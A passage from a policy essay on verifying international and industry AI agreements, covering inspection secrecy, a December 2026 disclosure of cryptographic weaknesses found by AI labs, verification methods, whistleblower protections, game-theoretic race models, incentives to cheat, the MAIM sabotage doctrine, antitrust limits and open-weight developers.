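The UN panel can publish everything it knows because no one is required to give it confidential information. METR's staff at Anthropic know far more, but the company can stop them from disclosing it.

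### Why a state might refuse inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. Arms races are expensive, so rivals would gain by agreeing to build less, but each would need to know that the other was not cheating. Inspection good enough to reveal cheating often also reveals where the weapons are and how to destroy them. A state that fears attack refuses such inspection, its rival refuses an agreement it cannot check, and both keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the Cold War superpowers. These races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

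A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a government gains 10 if it cheats successfully and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability *p*, it stays honest when 40*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), so inspectors need a better than 20% chance of catching it. Suppose also that the agreement saves the government 5 in military spending, but inspections that good make an attack more likely, which it counts as a loss of 8. It will refuse to sign, even if it never meant to cheat. If equally effective inspections reduced that loss to 3, it would sign.

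Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors. American officials told The New York Times in January 1999 that their spies had worked under cover of the UN inspections.

The argument fails when inspection adds little to what a rival already knows. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and to check compliance with satellites, which both were already using. The argument also fails when the information doesn't help an attacker. Knowing how many warheads a submarine carries, for example, does not help anyone find it at sea. Under the 2010 New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

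### What an AI inspection would expose

Model weights are more sensitive than the location of a missile, because an inspector who copies them has the model itself. But few checks require anyone to take the weights out of the building, and an inspector can compare a hash of the weights without seeing them.

Algorithms are harder to protect, because a good idea for training models can fit on one page, and an inspector who has read it can't be made to forget it. MIRI's treaty would be especially intrusive here, because its inspectors would have to check which methods developers used.

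Customer data belongs to outside organisations, such as hospitals or foreign ministries, and the developer may have no right to show it to inspectors. Military uses fit Coe and Vaynman's argument most closely, because an army's requests to a model could reveal what it plans to attack. Governments will probably demand an exemption for military data centres, like the one the EU's AI Act already gives military systems. But a government could then train a forbidden model in an exempt data centre.

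The case for secrecy is weakest for large data centres and their chips. Satellites can already find the biggest sites, and inspectors can count the chips without learning much about what they do. An agreement could therefore start with hardware and leave algorithms until inspectors have better tools. The risk of theft may also weaken the case for secrecy. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to state hackers. If a rival can already steal a secret, showing it to an inspector adds less risk than the company suggests.

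### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

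| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI | The companies' fast progress on code-breaking mathematics, and later the weaknesses | From the summer |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use; perhaps more | By 3 December, through classified channels |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Enough for its chief executive to call the matter serious | By early December |
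| The public and most governments | That weaknesses existed, and that people should change to the newer standards | From 2 December |

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. Anthropic stopped in October and Google in November, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, which also lists OpenAI among the companies that paused. On 8 December, the NSA disputed that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts of the pause rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on the main point. The joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing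 legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing it.

There is a good case for keeping the methods secret, because replacing cryptography means changing a huge number of devices and programs, while a company can fix an ordinary software flaw in days. Anthropic and OpenAI expect replacing it in their own systems to take until the first half of 2027. In July, by contrast, Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing them therefore let other researchers check the work at little risk.

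But secrecy can only delay other developers. Two companies made their discoveries separately within months of each other, so a third developer, perhaps a Chinese one, may well do the same.

The case for hiding the algorithms' names is weaker. Naming them would help attackers aim their own models, but it would also help programmers decide what to replace first. People were already guessing. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda used the NSA's own guidance to infer that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common way of securing web traffic. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source. If they are right, withholding the name gave little protection and left people who maintain important software relying on rumours. Bitcoin's price plunged, and an American official had to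 assure people that "the world is not ending", as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending*.

The public also has to trust an agency with two conflicting jobs. The NSA helps protect American communications and also breaks into foreign ones. It is considering a rule that would give it a "first look" at significant findings, which it could use for spying before anyone fixed the weaknesses. It did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 hackers leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting that flaw, and a month later criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

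### Governments outside the circle

Britain was one of the better-informed governments, yet it still depended on the United States. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA". His confirmation was useful to everyone else because a second government had now vouched for the discovery, but it would be stronger evidence if British mathematicians had checked the result themselves.

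Germany's cybersecurity office also recommended a quick switch to quantum-safe cryptography, as *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports. A government that has not seen the findings can follow such advice, but it can't judge which systems need attention first. European officials fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to decide what is secure, according to *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026). The AI Act's incident rules would not have helped them much, because a laboratory discovery that has harmed nobody does not count as a serious incident.

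China is in an even harder position. Its SM2 standard uses 256-bit elliptic curves, so if Valsorda is right, Chinese banks may have the same problem as American ones. Washington has some interest in preventing a Chinese banking crisis, but a warning through the planned incident channel would also show Chinese code-breakers where to look.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, American monitoring is stronger than Executive Order 14409 suggests, since the order rules out mandatory licences. But other countries cannot rely on this monitoring, because they don't know which models the NSA examined, what standard it applied, or whether it considered dangers to anyone outside the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI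 has defended the government's role in this case, saying it was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

### Four ways to check without seeing everything

An inspector may need to know only one thing, such as whether a company trained a model above an agreed limit. Researchers and governments have developed four main ways to check such facts while protecting other secrets.

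| Method | What the inspector learns | How ready it is | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | What the operator leaves uncovered | Rules exist for chemical weapons, but not for AI | Preparation time, which a cheat can use |
| Sealed facility | A yes or no | Prototypes for nuclear warheads; a design for AI | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors |
| Cleared inspectors | Nearly everything | Routine within governments | Months of vetting, and the public has to trust them |
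| Cryptographic proof | That one statement is true | Hashes are ready; proofs for large models are too slow for routine use | Almost nothing for a hash; about 1,600 times the original computing time in one test of a proof |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. Its detailed rules for managed access allow the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, but the host must then try to show in some other way that what it hid does not violate the convention. Inspectors can also pick buildings at random to enter. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules have had no real test. They give the host up to 108 hours before it must let inspectors inside the site. An operator could delete a model's weights in minutes, so a similar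 agreement for AI would have to require that logs be preserved before inspectors set out.

A sealed facility suits yes-or-no questions. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a detector that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or a red light. The owner of the plutonium feared that the device might secretly record more, and inspectors feared that the owner might rig it to show green. The three never put it into use. For AI, the facility would re-run samples of a data centre's work, as in Cankaya's design.

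A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A one-terabyte file of weights contains 8 trillion bits, so smuggling it out at one answer a minute would take about 15 million years. But an inspector who could choose any question might learn a valuable secret from a single answer, for example by asking whether the company used a particular training method. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

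Inspectors with security clearances can follow an unexpected clue, which a machine limited to a fixed list of questions cannot do. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened a centre in Banbury, in Britain, where staff with British security clearances examined its source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and British officials later oversaw it. The overseers reported in 2018 that they could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. This suggests that a Chinese company will show its code to people cleared by a rival government if it wants access to a market badly enough. But a similar centre for frontier AI would reveal more, because the staff might see training methods that competitors could use.

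A cryptographic proof could have helped in December. The companies could have published a hash of their findings combined with a long random number, which would have stopped anyone from testing guesses against the hash. Once they released the findings, anyone could have checked that they were unchanged, though not that they were correct. The companies could also have proved that an attack worked without explaining it, by solving a test problem chosen by an outside cryptographer. They had not broken full-strength encryption, so the test would have needed a smaller version of the code. It would have revealed which algorithm they had attacked, but not how.

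### What insiders can reveal

Employees can report things that no inspector thought to ask about. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and the break-in became known only when two people described it to The New York Times in July 2024. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. OpenAI's staff had also raised concerns before the Hugging Face breach, according to reports in September 2026.

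California's SB 53 has protected some of these people since January 2026. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that its activities create a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But an engineer who maintains the data centre might not qualify for SB 53's protection. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous experiment may be legal.

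The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. They protect contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Protection for going to the press matters because the AI Office has so few staff to follow up reports. Neither law was written to protect a Californian employee who wants to warn the government of Australia or China.

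Confidentiality agreements can silence people even where the law would protect them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the news outlet Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from them. Since 2016, American federal law has let employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law, even if their contract forbids it. Few people will risk a lawsuit by relying on their own reading of the law, so companies could help by stating in the contract what staff may report and to whom.

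The NSA's reported plans could make it harder for employees to disclose what they find. Soghoian understands that people briefed on the December findings are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. If the government required security clearances for AI research into cryptography and classified the results, an employee who told a reporter could face prison as well as a lawsuit. Cleared employees can still go to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. But those officials also work in secret, and a foreign government whose banks used the weak cryptography might never hear about the complaint.

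## Competition in these cases: why rivals join, cheat or stay out

Even if inspectors could check everything without exposing secrets, some developers and governments would refuse an agreement because they hope to win. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why slowing down together is so difficult.

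### Rival companies and rival states

Companies compete for customers, staff and investors, while states compete for security. A government can impose the same rule on all the companies in its territory, but nobody can impose a rule on both the United States and China. The reasons in the table are partly inferred from what the parties did.

| Case | Rivals | Why some joined | Why others stayed out |
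|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies | It costs little and may calm voters | Unclear for Microsoft and Amazon |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies | It is the easiest way to show compliance in a large market | Meta objected to legal uncertainty |
| US–China incident channel | States | It may prevent a misunderstanding and allows no inspections | Nobody invited other countries |
| Call by 21 countries | States | Most signatories have little frontier AI to slow down | The United States rejects global governance; China prefers the UN |
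| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | States | Members get civilian technology, and their neighbours are bound too | India, Pakistan and Israel wanted to keep the option of a bomb |

Governments and companies have mostly joined agreements when doing so would not put them behind a rival. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies' data centres had also provoked opposition from voters of both political parties. An accord that does not change how fast each company develops AI can help them with this shared problem without giving any of them an advantage.

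The United States and China have found it harder to separate AI safety from their rivalry. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they were still at odds over AI chips. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought farm trade would be an easier place to start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. It adds that racing would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on the safety research both need.

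### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

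A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

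*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A higher *μ* increases it, because skipping precautions helps a team less when capability decides the race. The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
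| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. If its lead is Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, so the risk of disaster is 80%. Teams that don't know they are closely matched have no reason to cut precautions that much. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk because they have little other hope of winning.

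In the last two rows, however, where enmity is lower, publishing everyone's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. When *μ* is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

According to the model, publishing how capable each competitor is can be dangerous, because two companies that learn they are equally capable may each decide to skip a test. But the teams in the model learn only about capability. They can't watch one another's precautions or promise to match them, and they choose only once. The result is therefore a stronger argument against ranking competitors by capability than against inspecting how carefully they work.

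### What later models change

In the 2013 model even the smallest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this with a race between two states in which luck also matters. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and a 98% chance at *m* = 20. Public information can reveal that the rivals are close, which makes them reckless, or that they are far apart, which lets them relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is usually stronger, so public information is riskier than private information only when a lead is highly decisive.

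The development of the atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can drive competition. American officials feared that Germany was close to a bomb, which gave them a reason to hurry. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Once the leading company gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. Let *λ* be the effective rate of disaster if both race. Then:

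- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies can't sustain a slower pace;
- between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing can last;
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but constant racing cannot.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At *λ* = 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Faster safety research helps, because at *g* = 0.9 the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

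Hidden models make pacing harder. If a company can develop a model internally for a time *L* before its rival finds out, it can gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *L* is six months and *g* = 0.5, the lead is three months of progress at top speed. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from letting an evaluator such as METR report on their internal progress, because rivals then learn of it sooner.

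In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that the other might never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Detection has to become faster still before stopping early makes sense again.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so,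 and when they were behind. Unlike an AI disaster, a player's setback did not hurt the opponent. Still, the pattern fits the theory that people take risks partly because they see a rival taking them.

None of these studies measured a real AI company or government, but they give monitors more reason to report quickly on what rivals are doing than to publish frequent rankings of whose model is best.

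### When cheating pays

Suppose a party to an agreement gains *G* if it cheats unnoticed and loses *L* if someone catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating pays when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

| Chance of detection | Cheating pays when the gain exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 × the loss |
| 60% | 1.5 × the loss |
| 90% | 9 × the loss |
| 99% | 99 × the loss |

*G* is limited for a company that expects a few months of extra sales, so a large fine may outweigh it. But if a government believes, rightly or wrongly, that the first superintelligence will determine who holds power for generations, *G* is so large that even a 99% chance of detection might not deter it from cheating.

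Late detection makes *L* small, because a fine imposed after a model exists does not remove the model, and the cheat may by then be strong enough to ignore the fine. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can do doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, six months of secret work while everyone else paused would about triple the length of tasks the cheat's models could do.

If a cheat who is caught keeps a share *k* of the gain *G*, cheating has a positive expected value when (1 − *p*)*G* + *p*(*kG* − *L*) > 0. At *p* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.5, that happens once *G* exceeds 0.86*L*, compared with 1.5*L* if the cheat keeps nothing. Inspectors who find the same number of violations sooner can therefore deter more of them, because cheats keep less of the gain.

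Raising the penalty can also hurt honest parties. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party with probability *q*, that party expects to lose *qL*, and cheating pays when (1 − *p*)*G* > (*p* − *q*)*L*. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, cheating pays once *G* exceeds 1.25*L*, compared with 1.5*L* if there were no false accusations. A very large *L* may also deter honest developers from joining. Better detection and fewer false alarms discourage cheating without a larger penalty.

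### What can follow a breach

Publicity is the mildest response. It requires almost nothing from a monitor and can hurt a company whose customers, staff and investors are free to leave. It has less effect on a government that controls the press or that most people already distrust. For example, North Korea's false declaration was public for years before the country first tested a bomb.

Losing a market hurts a company more than a fine does. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. If the chance of detection is 60%, cheating pays once it brings in more than €900 million, a little over two weeks of that company's turnover. Such a fine may deter careless paperwork, but probably not a secret attempt to get ahead of rivals. An order to withdraw the model from Europe could cost the company far more.

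Cutting off chips is slower. It affects a developer's next training run and its ability to serve customers, but the developer keeps the models it has already trained. The United States can make this threat because its companies design the leading chips and its allies supply much of the equipment used to make them. The threat also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken future threats.

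Sanctions are also harder to impose on the United States or China, because either can veto action by the UN Security Council. Other governments could act without the Council, but the sanctions would hurt them too. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in motors and weapons, which forced some carmakers to interrupt production. The current US–China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Chinese officials would know that an American president who wanted to punish a Chinese breach of an AI agreement would have to decide whether it was worth ending the truce.

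### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a harsher response in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They expect any great power to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could gain total dominance through it. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

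The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. One suggested trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Each side would warn the other in advance and could back down between steps. Governments would also put data centres far from cities so an attack would kill fewer people.

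Sabotage targets what a rival would gain by cheating. A fine leaves the cheat with its lead, but destroying its data centre might prevent it from ever gaining one. The threat also requires no treaty or Security Council vote.

The main objection is that a rival's progress is hard to detect. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack, or it might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. The success of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, even though the company had worked fairly openly. METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold of this kind even with access to unpublished data. A foreign intelligence agency would have much less evidence, and a mistake could start a war.

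In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, raises other problems with MAIM. Companies automate research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line that would trigger sabotage. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The proposal is also partly circular, because states would threaten sabotage to obtain the transparency they need to know when to threaten it. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see.

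Others doubt the incentives. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, much as it would if it were attacked, so it might as well continue. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, questions whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a state that races changes what its rival thinks it must do, so the fear of a race can cause one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and making each country harder to damage.

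Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states will spy on one another and consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine, so clear warnings and agreed steps would reduce tension. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough to respond, while Abecassis thinks it could be much faster. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a threat can be useful without stopping a project, for example if it pushes a rival towards less risky methods or makes it spend money on protection.

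They are right that sabotage is possible without their proposal, but their comparison with American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme suggests that it could seriously harm monitoring. The attacks damaged the plants, but inspectors then lost track of the enriched uranium. A government that bombed a data centre might destroy the chips but fail to find every copy of the weights, and lose whatever access it had. The threat of sabotage seems more useful as a reason to accept inspection than as a replacement for it.

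### What companies may agree among themselves

Companies already share some safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the six agreed to tell one another about exploitable flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and worrying new capabilities. A company that finds a new way around safeguards can warn its competitors before criminals use it against their models. But the members are all American, and each decides what to report.

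This kind of sharing causes few legal problems. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. Sharing test methods is usually acceptable too. Exchanging release dates, prices or detailed research plans is much riskier, because competitors could use them to avoid competing.

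An agreement to slow down is harder to defend. It would delay better products for customers, which looks like the kind of restriction antitrust law exists to prevent. Making the agreement for safety reasons may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

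Regulators have also acted against companies that held back technology together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that held back together would be delaying a danger rather than a safety improvement, and a court might consider that difference important. But relying on it would be a large risk for a company, since private plaintiffs in the United States can claim three times their losses.

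Each company is still free to slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it announced a six-week delay to its next training run. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned agreement, though a favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits or bind European regulators. OpenAI's proposed common limits would carry much less legal risk if Congress required them or exempted them from antitrust law.

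Competition law restricts agreements between rivals for good reason. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics fear government help with pacing would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. A pause that stopped everyone at the current frontier would leave today's leaders in front. An exemption could reduce that risk by covering only specific safety measures, expiring after a fixed time and letting smaller developers take part.

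### Developers outside the agreements

Any agreement among the leaders has to account for open-weight developers, the strongest of which are Chinese and some months behind. If the gap is six months, METR's trend suggests that the best open-weight model could do tasks about a third as long as those the best public model can do, or roughly 8 hours instead of 27. The open-weight developers would catch up if the leaders stopped for six months and they kept their pace.

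If the leaders paused, the followers might slow down too, because some learn from the leaders' outputs and published methods. But they would still have their own researchers, and the pause would give them a chance to overtake the leaders. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard withholds a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A pause that let it catch up would therefore remove its restraint.

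Moonshot, a developer outside these agreements, decided by itself to remove cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot made the new weights public on 4 November, and by 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an independent index, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

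Removing the material reduced the model's hacking ability, roughly doubling its failures on the test from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because general programming skill is useful for attacks too. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the material that Moonshot left out. Moonshot took this precaution without any treaty, so staying outside one does not have to mean ignoring safety. But the company chose the precaution itself, and no outsider had a right to demand a stronger one before the release.

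A company that cheats by publishing a model's weights is certain to be detected, but only after people have made copies. A penalty could discourage the company from releasing the next model but would do nothing about those copies. To prevent harm, an agreement would have to include the developer before release.

One way to get a laggard to join is to offer it something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries, and finds that such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. For Moonshot, the offer might be access to chips or foreign markets in return for outside testing before it publishes any weights. Washington would have to relax controls meant to keep China behind. Moonshot would have to accept delays, which a competitor such as Alibaba or DeepSeek could exploit unless Beijing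 imposed the same tests on all of them.
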